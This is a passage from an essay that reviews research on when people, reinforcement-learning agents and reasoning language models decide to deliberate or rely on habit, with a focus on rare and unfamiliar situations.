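The agent has one Ω for all states, so Ω reflects the states it has just been in. Suppose its errors in common states have averaged 0.1 for a long time and η is 0.1. When it enters a rare state where the cached value is wrong by 5 points, Ω is still 0.1, so it relies on the cache. The error raises Ω to 0.59 only after the agent has acted. The agent is then more likely to deliberate over the next few choices, most of which are in common states where it doesn't need to. After twenty ordinary steps Ω is back to 0.16, and the rest of the increase is gone by the time the agent returns to the rare state thousands of steps later.

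A running average does help if unfamiliar states come in clusters. On a week's seaside holiday, one bad surprise on Monday could make the woman think harder until Friday. It would also help an agent that moved permanently to a new environment, where most of its predictions would be wrong at first.

The model describes people's choices fairly well, but the tasks can't show whether people also keep a separate record for each state. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 15 people made two choices in a row to avoid electric shocks. The task had one starting state, four intermediate states and four outcomes, and the rules changed every three to seven trials. With so few states and such frequent changes, recent errors are a good guide to what will happen next.

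### When the planner is unsure too

Planning is less worthwhile if the planner is undertrained too, and people seem to take this into account. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* tested this by changing how predictably people's choices led to the next state. It also compared 117 versions of a model of how people switch between planning and cached values. In the best-fitting version, people planned more when the task offered more options, but relied more on cached values when the next state was very hard to predict. When the task was both complex and unpredictable, they leaned towards cached values more than expected from either factor alone.

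Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, found a similar effect in 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients relied more on habit than 30 healthy people did. According to the fitted model, this was because their planning was more uncertain, not because they were more confident in their habits.

In rare states, uncertainty can make the agent either more or less likely to plan. An agent that judges its planner by recent errors may also rely on stored values when it should plan, if a run of failures in other states has lowered its confidence in planning.

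Keramati and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the planner always has perfect information. They acknowledge that their agent therefore wastes time early in learning, when it readily consults a planner that has no information yet. They expect this phase to be short, and argue that in real life a planner often has good information even about places the agent has never been. An animal can see food across an open field, and people can be told the rules of a task. The woman can see a card reader on her first visit to a stall. When the relevant facts are in plain view, a lack of visits handicaps the planner much less than it handicaps the cache, which strengthens the objection.

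### How well do neural networks detect unfamiliar inputs?

An agent in a small environment can keep a count or a distribution for every state. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) explains that agents in large or continuous environments usually have to estimate their uncertainty with a neural network, which is considerably harder.

The standard way to measure uncertainty is with an *ensemble*, a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. The more their answers differ, the higher the estimated uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks give similar values where data are plentiful and different values where data are scarce. The objection depends on this pattern, and *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) calls ensembles a reliable standard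 for estimating uncertainty about values.

Recent measurements partly support this. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods of estimating uncertainty in image recognition. The researchers trained networks on one large collection of photographs, then tested whether the networks were more uncertain about images from quite different collections. Ensembles clearly beat a single network. *Evidential* methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty directly, were among the worst.

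But on a test of picking out likely mistakes among ordinary images, a single network did about as well as most of the more elaborate methods. An uncertainty signal that works well in common states may therefore be unreliable in rare ones, and an agent that checks its signal mostly in common states won't find this out.

Networks that output their own uncertainty learn that output from data too, so it can be unreliable where they have little data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that a network's learned estimate of the noise in its data is valid only inside the training set. Earlier, Kang and colleagues found that networks tend to move toward a constant prediction when their inputs are unfamiliar. If a network's uncertainty output does the same, it may be low in rare states because it is typically low in common ones.

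Ensembles can also understate uncertainty. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks trained on graphs, such as maps of links between documents, ended up with different weights but nearly identical predictions, so their disagreement almost vanished. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tested models of turbulent flow on inputs outside their training range. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that calculates its uncertainty exactly, represented uncertainty best. An ensemble came second but was overconfident at the edge of its training data.

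Even an exact calculation depends on which possibilities the agent considers. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates two categories with a straight line. For an input far from the line, every plausible position of the line gives the same answer, so the classifier is confident however unfamiliar the input is. Likewise, if the woman assumed that all markets work alike, her experience on Fridays would make her confident about the seaside market.

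The most direct evidence about values comes from Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. They first trained networks on a simple curve with data in separate clusters. The uncertainty of a ten-member ensemble collapsed in the gaps between clusters, where it should have been high. A second method adds a different fixed random function to each network's output and trains the network to cancel it. The networks learn to do this where there are data, and should still differ elsewhere. With the usual random functions, uncertainty still collapsed in the gaps, because these functions were almost straight lines and the data at either end largely determined the values in between. With random functions that varied more over short distances, uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

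Diaz-Bone and colleagues then studied an agent learning to swing up and balance a pole. They labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar by how often the agent's policy visited them, and checked whether its uncertainty about values was higher in the unfamiliar ones. Under ordinary temporal-difference learning, the random functions added noise to the targets that the network was learning from. When the researchers trained the uncertainty separately from the rewards, it was a better indicator of which states were rarely visited and matched the actual errors in the values more closely.

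These results show that a neural network may not be unsure in every rare state, though better training can make it unsure more often. The tests concern scarce data, but a stale value may rest on plenty of old data. Ten networks trained on the woman's hundred visits to her home-town market could all predict nearly the same price for cheese at a stall that closed years ago.

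## Do people misjudge when to think in unfamiliar situations?

In several experiments, people misjudged how much mental effort a new situation deserved. Some made too much effort and others too little, apparently depending in part on what they had practised.

### Too much effort in a new combination

In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) tested the learned value of control model, in which people predict from the features of a situation whether effort will be worthwhile. If people add up the features, as the model assumes, they can misjudge a new combination of familiar features.

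Thirty adults saw colour words printed in ink of a different colour. On each trial they could respond to the word, which is nearly automatic, or name the ink colour, which takes effort. Only one response earned points, and they had to learn which from experience. In the first 320 trials, a single feature indicated the correct response. For example, blue ink might mean that naming the ink earned points, and so might the word RED, but the two never appeared together. In the last 200 trials they sometimes did, and then only responding to the word earned points. Anyone who added up the two features therefore had twice as much reason to name the ink, even though the easier response was correct.

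People wrongly named the ink more often when the combination of colour and word was misleading. The odds of this error were about twice as high (a logistic regression coefficient of 0.66) as on comparison trials, where reading was also rewarded but the colours and words had favoured neither task in training. For example, a person who named the ink on 30% of the comparison trials would name it on about 45% of the misleading ones.

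The experimenters also divided people into three groups of ten, for whom 0%, 20% or 50% of the last 200 trials were reminders of the earlier training. Each reminder contained only one of the effort-predicting features, and naming the ink was still worth the effort. People who saw more reminders made the mistake more often on the misleading combinations. The coefficient was 0.03, apparently per percentage point, so going from no reminders to 50% multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 4.5, enough to raise an error rate of 20% to 53%.

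People improved with practice, but their error rate stayed high throughout the 40 misleading trials. The woman would need 120 years to visit the seaside market that many times. Participants also avoided the problem of one-sided feedback, because after each mistake the screen showed the points they had missed.

To the experimenters' surprise, the reminders also made people name the ink more often on the comparison trials, which shared no colour or word with the reminders. This happened even though naming the ink was rewarded on half of the trials in every group. Bustamante and colleagues suggest that people quickly learn how much effort a whole task deserves and only later learn about its particular features. If so, a person in an unfamiliar situation starts from a general impression of how worthwhile effort is, as the woman did when she judged the seaside market by her Fridays.

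The study is good evidence that people apply a learned estimate of the value of effort in situations where it is wrong, and that more practice elsewhere can make the error worse. It isn't evidence of a general bias towards too little thought, since the participants erred by thinking too much.

An earlier experiment by Krebs and colleagues, as Bustamante and colleagues describe it, seems to show people making too little effort. People always had to name the ink colour of a word, and earned money for some colours but not others. They became faster and more accurate with the paying colours. But they did worse when the word named a paying colour and the ink was a different colour, even though the words never predicted money.

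According to the model, people learned from the trials on which word and ink matched. When green ink earned money and the word GREEN appeared in green, they could collect the money just by reading. On this account, they learned that the word GREEN called for little effort, and then made too little effort when it appeared in another colour. Krebs and colleagues observed only performance, so the lack of effort is an inference. Bustamante and colleagues also point out that people generally prefer easier tasks, which could explain the result without any learned estimate.

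### Planning less than pays

He, Jain and Lieder (2022) used a maze game to study planning in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*. Participants guided a spider through a maze of circles, each of which hid a gain or a loss, and their score was the sum along the route they chose. They could click on a circle to reveal its number for a fee, and the researchers measured planning by the number of clicks. Each of the 208 participants played 35 mazes under one of four conditions.

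| Possible numbers | Fee per click | Average gain from a first click, before the fee | Average clicks per maze | Trend over 35 mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1000 to 100 | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | Rising |
| −1000 to 100 | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | Rising |
| −6 to 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | Falling |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | Falling |

The gains in the third column follow from the lists of possible numbers. In the narrow range these were −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6, so an unseen circle was worth 0 on average. A person who clicks can head for the circle if its number is positive and take another route if it isn't. The average gain is therefore (2 + 4 + 6)/6 = 2. In the wide range, a click is mainly useful for avoiding the −1000.

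On average, then, people learned to match how much they planned to how much planning helped. But in the narrow range they may have planned too little. He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, compared people's clicks with the resource-rational strategy, which earns the most after fees. Where planning was less beneficial, people cut their clicks below that strategy's level and settled there. A click gains at most 2 points on average, so at a fee of 5 points the best number of clicks is zero, and nobody can click less than that. The shortfall must therefore come from the people charged 1 point per click.

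He and Lieder suspect that planning takes mental effort as well as the fee, and their models leave that effort out. In that case, people may have been right to stop when they did. One-sided feedback is another possible explanation, because people who stop clicking no longer find out what a click would have gained them. We can't distinguish these explanations by the number of clicks. If people did plan too little, they did so in a familiar situation, after many similar mazes.

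A later experiment, in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024), used a less familiar problem: a maze that required a strategy people were unlikely to know. One branch began with a gain and had two circles at its far end, one holding +50 and the other −50. Revealing either circle used up 30 points, while a click near the start used only 1. But revealing one showed where both numbers were, so it turned an even chance of +50 or −50 into a certain +50. The best strategy was to find the right branch with the 1-point clicks and then spend 30 points to reveal one of the two circles.

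On the first trial, 0.79% of the 349 people in the analysis used this strategy. After 120 trials, 28.57% did. The instructions included the score that the best strategy could reach. Most people therefore failed to learn which thinking was worth doing, despite having far more practice than anyone gets in a rare situation.

He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, fitted eight models to the same people's clicks. About 9% of people best matched models that calculate, after every click, the payoff from stopping now. These people made 0.43 clicks per trial, compared with 1.70 for the others, and scored lower (−7.79 against −2.48). Considering explicitly whether to stop doesn't seem to have helped them, but the causation is unclear, because such a model might simply fit people who click very little for some other reason.

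### Missing a rare event or giving it too little weight

Thinking again in a well-known state usually doesn't help, but occasionally it helps a lot. Research on *decisions from experience* suggests that people who learn the value of thinking from experience will tend to undervalue this rare benefit.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample each as often as they liked before choosing one for real money. One problem offered a 10% chance of 32 points or a certain 3 points. The gamble is slightly better on average, and 48% of those who read the odds chose it, compared with 20% of those who sampled. When the chance of 32 was only 2.5% and the alternative was a 25% chance of 3, the figures were 64%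 and 12%. The average gap across six problems was 36 percentage points, and the direction of the gap in every problem was consistent with the idea that people who sample give rare events too little weight.

Many participants never saw the rare event. They drew a median of 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from a button that pays 32 on 10% of draws has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. In that problem, 18 of the 25 people who sampled never saw it. Ignoring an outcome you have never seen is different from seeing it and giving it too little weight.

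To separate the two, Hertwig and colleagues looked at how often each person had met the rare event. When the event was good, people chose the option containing it 23% of the time if they had met it less often than the odds implied, and 58% of the time if they had met it at least that often. People who read the odds of the same problems chose it 59% of the time on average, so meeting the event too rarely seems to explain most of the gap. But the 58% comes from only 19 choices, and some of those people had met the event more often than expected, which could hide some underweighting.

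People may also give more weight to what they have seen recently. The second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is less likely to have happened recently, so it can have less influence even on someone who has seen it.

Fox and Hadar (2006) suggested that sampling error explained the description-experience gap, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained when sampling error was almost absent. They also found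 that the recency effect depended on people being free to decide when to stop sampling.

Suppose deliberating is worthwhile on 10% of occasions, and a thousand people each try it 20 times and estimate that rate from their results. By the calculation that Hertwig and colleagues give for any event with these odds, 392 of them will underestimate the rate and 323 will overestimate it, although the average estimate will be correct. Those with low estimates may then stop deliberating and never correct them.

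The problem is worse when deliberation helps less often. The woman's cached value is stale on about 0.7% of Fridays, so if she deliberated on a hundred Fridays, she would have a 50% chance of never seeing it help. She might conclude that thinking about markets is pointless and apply that lesson at the seaside, where thinking would help on half of her visits.

This is probably the best reason from human experiments to expect estimates that are too low, not just inaccurate. The evidence is indirect, because people in these studies chose between gambles, not between thinking and acting. It also depends on the rare outcome being good. If thinking usually helped a little but occasionally caused a disaster, such as a missed flight, people who learned from small samples would tend to think too much.

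### Doubting an answer but giving it anyway

Trick questions provide some evidence that people can sense when they need to think. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but according to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018), the vast majority of university students say 10 cents. Thorstad argues that people who answer wrongly often show signs of knowing that they might be mistaken, so it was too hasty to explain their errors, as some early accounts did, by a failure to monitor their own thinking.

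Researchers look for such signs by comparing questions on which intuition is wrong with nearly identical ones on which it is right. For example, a question might describe someone who sounds like a doctor but was picked from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. In the control version, the group has 995 doctors and 5 nurses. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* (2023) reports that people who give the intuitive answer to both versions take longer on the misleading one, are less confident about it, and show more activity in brain regions associated with detecting conflict.

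People's confidence can drop only slightly when a question misleads them. In an experiment from *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), people got 20% of the misleading questions about groups right and 95% of the control questions, but they were only about 10% less confident on the misleading ones. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023) disputes that people have a clear sense of their errors. In its studies of questions like the bat-and-ball problem, people who answered wrongly still rated their confidence above the middle of the scale. In two of the studies, they were sometimes as confident as people who had correctly answered a question without a trick.

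A vague doubt doesn't prevent a joint failure if the person gives the intuitive answer anyway. Whether answering without further thought is under-deliberation depends on the stakes. Suppose a person loses 0.1 points by thinking but then always finds the right answer, and their doubt raises their estimated chance of error from 5% to 15%. If a mistake loses 1 point, they should now think, because the expected gain is 0.15 points. If it loses half a point, the expected gain is only 0.075 points, so they should answer without thinking. As Thorstad argues about shortcuts in general, a wrong answer to a single trick question doesn't show that a person manages their thinking badly.

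These results weaken the argument that both failures come from the same lack of experience, because a person's intuition can be wrong while their monitoring partly works. But the puzzles give people grounds to doubt their first answer, since everything needed for the right answer is on the page and most people know the arithmetic. When the woman returns to a market after ten years, nothing she remembers conflicts with her old habit. She might feel a similar doubt, but only if she noticed the card reader.

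### How often people met each situation

None of these experiments varied how often people met a situation and also measured whether their cached value was wrong and whether they judged thinking to be worthwhile. The maze experiments repeatedly gave people one kind of maze. The gambling experiments varied how rare an outcome was but did not measure deliberation. The research on trick questions varied whether intuition was misleading.

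Bustamante and colleagues came closest to answering this question. The misleading combinations made up 20% of the last 200 trials in every group, so the groups differed in their exposure to the features but not to the combinations. But the reminder trials, where effort was worthwhile, made up 20% of trials in one group and 50% in another. People made the necessary effort more reliably when these trials were more common, and their odds of a mistake were about 45% lower. This is what we would expect if people make too little effort in less familiar situations.

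This evidence is weak, however, because a second analysis, which added response times, found no reliable difference, and because the reminders also made people name the ink more often on other trials. The two analyses disagreed again about another kind of trial where effort was worthwhile, which made up 50% of trials in one group and 30% in another. This time, only the analysis with response times found that people did worse when these trials were less common.

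Even the least common kind of trial in the experiment made up 10% of the last 200, so people saw it about 20 times within an hour. Naming the ink color was also both the act that took effort and the choice itself, so when someone read the word by mistake, the experiment couldn't show whether they had a wrong cached value, had judged the effort not worthwhile, or both.

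## What happens when machines learn when to think?

In experiments with people, researchers can rarely tell how much practice someone has had with a situation or exactly when that person stopped to think. When they build an agent, they can control its practice and record when it stops to think. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an agent with a fast policy, a planner, and a metacontroller that learns from reward whether to use the policy or the planner.

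### A metacontroller that never sees the state

The fast policy is a set of four neural networks that learned to imitate the planner on ten of an environment's 20 tasks, so the other ten are unfamiliar to it. At each decision, the metacontroller either takes the fast policy's next action or has the planner work out a short, medium or long sequence of actions, which the agent then carries out. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit per step. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, and it is worth making if the fast policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

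Labiosa and Hanna give their metacontroller the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and the metacontroller's own previous choice, along with the same figures for its last few decisions. They rejected the obvious design, which was to give it the state itself, because the metacontroller "would then face the same in-distribution/out-of-distribution problem" as the fast policy. It would choose well in the kinds of state it had trained in and unreliably elsewhere. This applies the second step of the argument as an engineering constraint.

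With this design, experience in any state can improve the decision in all of them. The woman who buys cheese had separate weights for "market" and "seaside", and she had never deliberated at the seaside. If her only feature were how unsure she felt, she could learn elsewhere that thinking helps when she is unsure, and apply that at the seaside. This works only if she feels unsure there, and neural networks are sometimes confident about unfamiliar inputs.

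The table shows the average return in five environments. A return of −24.3 means the agent used 24.3 units of time planning and acting.

| Environment | Metacontroller | Fast policy only | Best fixed planning strategy | Metacontroller without uncertainty | Metacontroller without history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium plans) | −73.9 | −110.7 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium plans) | −27.9 | −26.1 |
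| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long plans) | −16.1 | −21.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long plans) | −25.0 | −19.1 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short plans) | −41.2 | −40.7 |

The full metacontroller beat every fixed strategy in all five tasks. Its advantage was largest in Fetch, where a robot arm has to reach around obstacles, and in Box Push, where the agent pushes three boxes onto targets and one push into the wrong corner can ruin the task.

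The last two columns come from tests that removed one input at a time. Without the uncertainty score, the return in Box Push fell to −73.9. Labiosa and Hanna saw no substantial drop in DoorKey, Maze or Navigation, and suggest that the metacontroller used history and distance as a substitute for uncertainty there. The substitute can't have been very good, because the metacontroller without the score still beat the best fixed strategy only in Fetch. In DoorKey, Maze and Navigation, the metacontroller did about as well as an agent that always makes plans of one length, so it may have planned most of the time.

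These environments don't test what happens in rare states. The ten unfamiliar tasks were unfamiliar only to the fast policy, and they made up half of the tasks the metacontroller practised on. When Labiosa and Hanna varied the mix, the unfamiliar share was 80%, 50% or zero, but never small. A metacontroller that saw the raw state might have done just as well, since it would have had plenty of practice with every task. The tests didn't include one, so the reason for hiding the state is plausible but unproven. The planner also had a perfect model of each environment, so it avoided the problem of being undertrained itself.

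The tasks also did not change over time. In a further experiment, the fast policy kept learning from the planner's actions. Its uncertainty fell, and the metacontroller gradually stopped planning in all three environments tested, which was the right response. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether a metacontroller could also track a fast policy that gets worse. A change in the world would be a difficult case, because the four networks could still give the same outdated answer. The agent might notice from its history that it was no longer getting closer to the goal. In Navigation, the metacontroller apparently did something similar, switching to planning when the fast policy got stuck on an object. But noticing takes a few steps, and in Box Push the agent may have made an irreversible mistake by then.

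An earlier metacontroller did receive the raw state as input. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) gave it a task in which a spaceship fires its thrusters once and then has to drift past up to five planets to reach its mothership. Before firing, the metacontroller could simulate up to ten options, with a small penalty for each. It ran more simulations for scenes that a version without simulation handled badly. Its total penalty, for misses and simulations combined, was typically 11% or 15% lower than with the best fixed number of simulations, depending on the simulator. So a metacontroller can learn to judge difficulty from the raw state, at least when it is tested on the same kinds of scene it was trained on. Hamrick and colleagues did not test it on unfamiliar kinds.

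### How a language model learns whether to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a response can contain tens of thousands of them. Some models can also answer directly, and recent training methods teach them when to do so. The first token marks the choice and the rest of the response follows it, so selecting this token serves the same function as the metacontroller.

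A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several responses to the same question and gives each a reward, r. It then calculates each response's *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This includes the first token, which sets the mode, so the model gradually learns which mode to choose. A group of responses to the same question can contain both modes, so training can compare reasoning with not reasoning on that question. An agent that acts only once per visit can't make this comparison.

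To discourage needless reasoning, researchers often give short correct answers a higher reward. Suppose a model writes eight correct responses, four short ones that earn 1.2 and four long ones that earn 1.0. The average is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each long response has an advantage of −1. A wrong response has the same advantage in a group where half the responses earn 1 and half earn 0, so training discourages the long correct responses as strongly as it would discourage those wrong ones.

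When a short answer is enough, it is reasonable for a model to learn to reason less. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so it may also start to reason less on the rare questions that need more reasoning.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by giving short correct answers a small bonus after calculating the advantages, which leaves long correct answers unaffected. It also corrects a second bias, which arises because the usual method averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response. The token that announces the mode has a weight of 1/200 in a 200-token answer but only 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token one, so a successful short answer has fifty times as much effect on the model's choice of mode as a successful long one. To correct this, Xu and colleagues gave more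 weight to long responses and multiplied the weight of the first token by ten. Without that multiplication, the model's mix of modes hardly changed during training.

Both biases favour short answers, which is another reason to expect deliberation estimates to be too low, at least in models that learn this way.

### When one mode drives out the others

The model can compare the modes only while it keeps using each of them. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) describe how one mode can take over, which they call *routing collapse*. The model uses a mode with a slightly higher reward more often, so training reinforces that mode more often, until the model uses only that mode.

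A simple version shows why this is hard to reverse. Let p be the probability that the model reasons at length instead of answering briefly, and suppose that it doesn't yet distinguish between questions. An average training step without the division by the standard deviation then changes the log-odds of long reasoning by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (average reward for long − average reward for short)

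Any lasting difference in reward between long and short responses, however small, pushes p, the probability of a long response, towards 0 or 1. As p nears either end, p × (1 − p) shrinks and learning slows. At p = 1%, the model learns 25 times more slowly than at p = 50%. The problem of one-sided feedback also returns, because 92% of groups of eight responses contain no long response to compare with the short ones.

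Suppose brief answers earn 0.1 more than long reasoning on 99% of questions, but on the other 1% only long reasoning gets the right answer, which earns 1 more. On average, brief answers earn 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.089 more. Unless the model learns to recognise the rare questions before it collapses to brief answers, it will answer them briefly too.

Kassenaar and colleagues first observed collapse in Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and gave it a short and a long mode. In every configuration, the model collapsed to a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It always chose the long mode when there was no bonus for short answers, and always chose the short mode when the bonus was too large.

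The collapse did little harm in this case, because long reasoning had almost no advantage over short reasoning. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens didn't correct the failed ones. The choice of mode also had little effect on what the model did, since responses averaged about 1,000 tokens in both modes.

Kassenaar and colleagues then moved to MATH, a collection of competition problems of widely varying difficulty, and used three modes: answering almost at once, reasoning briefly, and reasoning at length. They counted an answer as wrong if it exceeded its mode's token limit, which was 1,024 for the quickest mode and 3,000 for the brief one. Early in training they forced two of every eight responses into each mode, and they adjusted the advantages to favour modes the model was underusing. After 90 steps the model used the three modes for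 about 20%, 32% and 47% of its responses.

A model can collapse on one kind of problem even when its overall mix is balanced. If that kind makes up a thousandth of the training data, the model could stop reasoning about it altogether and the overall percentages would barely change.

### Hard problems and rare ones

After this training, the model usually chose to answer almost at once on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, a set of problems it had not trained on, and to reason at length on the hardest. It got 78.2% of the MATH-500 problems right, compared with 79.6% for the original model, and used 41% fewer tokens. It used 76% fewer tokens than the original on grade-school word problems, but only 12% fewer on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are much harder.

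Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often it answered without reasoning.

| Problems | Answered directly, before reinforcement learning | Answered directly, after | Accuracy after | Accuracy if always reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 45.2% | 77.6% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
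| AIME 2025 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 64.6% | 59.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen equal numbers of examples with and without reasoning, and its choice of whether to reason hardly depended on a problem's difficulty. Reinforcement learning taught it to tell easy problems from hard ones. It became more accurate than a version that always reasoned and used 43.9% fewer tokens on average.

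Both studies are good evidence that a language model can learn to reason more about harder problems. They provide much less evidence about rare problems, which can be easy. AIME problems are hard, but both models trained on large collections of mathematics problems, so they had many chances to learn that such problems need thought.

### Simple sums in an unusual base

Addition in base 7 is closer to a rare but easy problem. The digits run from 0 to 6, so 6 + 3 is written 12, meaning one seven and two ones. The method is simple, but such sums are presumably much less common in a model's training than sums in base 10.

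Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues gave sums like this to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses (*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, 2026). The models either went straight through the steps or checked their work and sometimes went back. On base-7 sums they mostly went straight through. When the researchers made them begin with "Okay", which tended to trigger checking, performance improved by up to 60%.

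In one example, a model with 8 billion parameters had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it correctly worked out that the second column gives 4 with 1 to carry, but then answered 116 instead of 146. Since 116 is the sum in base 10, the model may have reverted to its usual way of adding. When it began with "Okay", it solved the sum in two ways, compared the results and answered 146.

On simple factual questions, the models tended to make the opposite mistake, reasoning at length even though they did better with short responses. When asked for the capital of Greece, a small model answered Athens if its response began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki if it began with "Okay". Across the two tests, the models reasoned too much where a stored answer was good and too little where it was misleading, which is roughly the pattern that joint failures would produce.

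The choice of style also depended on irrelevant wording. On four sets of mathematics problems, changing how the reasoning began altered accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8. Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because training examples show which approach the writer took but not why, so a model picks up accidental cues instead.

In a test of this idea, smaller models had to choose between two chains of equations, only one of which led to the answer. As training went on, the models became very confident in their first step even when it was wrong, and reordering the equations could change which chain they chose. Over repeated attempts, they also found fewer correct solutions than they had earlier in training. This decline disappeared when the training examples included a short reason for each choice.

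The base-7 result is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a language model deliberating too little in a rare state. But Nguyen and colleagues compared these sums with factual questions, not with ordinary sums of the same length, and did not measure how often either appeared in training. The models could have skipped their checks just as often on ordinary sums and still been right because their stored answers were correct. The unusual sums would then differ only in having more errors in the stored answers, not in how often the models checked them.

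### Choosing before any reasoning

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, asked whether models that haven't been specially trained to choose when to reason can predict when reasoning will help. They tested several rules for deciding when to skip reasoning, and made a model skip it by inserting a ready-made thought, such as a statement that it had finished thinking.

Most of their test questions were mathematical, but one set, GPQA, covers graduate-level science. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 47.5% of the GPQA questions correctly when it always reasoned and 19.2% when it always skipped reasoning. On MATH-500 it scored 93.0% and 78.0%. From these four scores we can calculate how accurate each rule would have been if it had skipped reasoning just as often but at random.

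| Basis for skipping | MATH-500: skipped | Accuracy | If random | GPQA: skipped | Accuracy | If random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's stated confidence | 76.8% | 82.6% | 81.5% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Agreement among early answers | 34.6% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Asking whether it needs to reason | 26.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 20.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Internal uncertainty about a trial answer | 8.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 39.9% |

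The first three rules, which rely on what the model writes, did slightly better than chance on MATH-500 and slightly worse on GPQA. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the rules also did slightly better than chance on the AIME problems, which were even harder for the model than GPQA. But the differences are only one to three percentage points, so they could be noise.

The model is more clearly overconfident on GPQA. The first rule skipped reasoning only when the model rated itself "almost certain", its highest confidence level, which meant at least 90%. The model gave that rating on 54.5% of the questions. Without reasoning, it could answer only 19.2% of all the questions correctly, so at most about 35% of those confident answers can have been right. Most of them therefore fit the definition of a joint failure.

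GPQA offers four options per question, so an accuracy of 19.2% is worse than guessing. Some of the errors may have occurred simply because the model failed to give a usable answer after the inserted thought.

The fourth rule, which uses the probabilities the model assigns internally to a trial answer, did much better than chance on GPQA. Two other rules based on internal signals also beat chance, by smaller margins. So the model may contain useful information about its uncertainty that doesn't show in what it writes. However, Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for these rules by hand after trying several, so a rule that had to set its own threshold in advance would probably do worse.

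With a larger 32-billion-parameter model, it mattered less whether a rule chose correctly. The model often reasoned anyway after the inserted thought. On the AIME problems it even wrote more when told to skip reasoning, and on GPQA its accuracy was about the same either way.

### Unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar mazes

Xu and colleagues also tested their approach on GPQA, with more encouraging results. Their model had learned when to reason mainly from mathematics, yet it answered 50.4% of the science questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for a version that always reasoned and 35.3% for one that never did. It skipped reasoning on 31.3% of the questions. If the always-reasoning version had skipped reasoning on that many questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 43.7%. Part of the difference may come from better answers rather than better choices about when to reason,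 because the training improved both.

This is the best evidence here against the argument, since the model chose well in a subject where it had little practice at choosing. But a new subject may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than an unusual case within a familiar subject. A physics question doesn't look like algebra, whereas a sum in base 7 looks much like any other sum.

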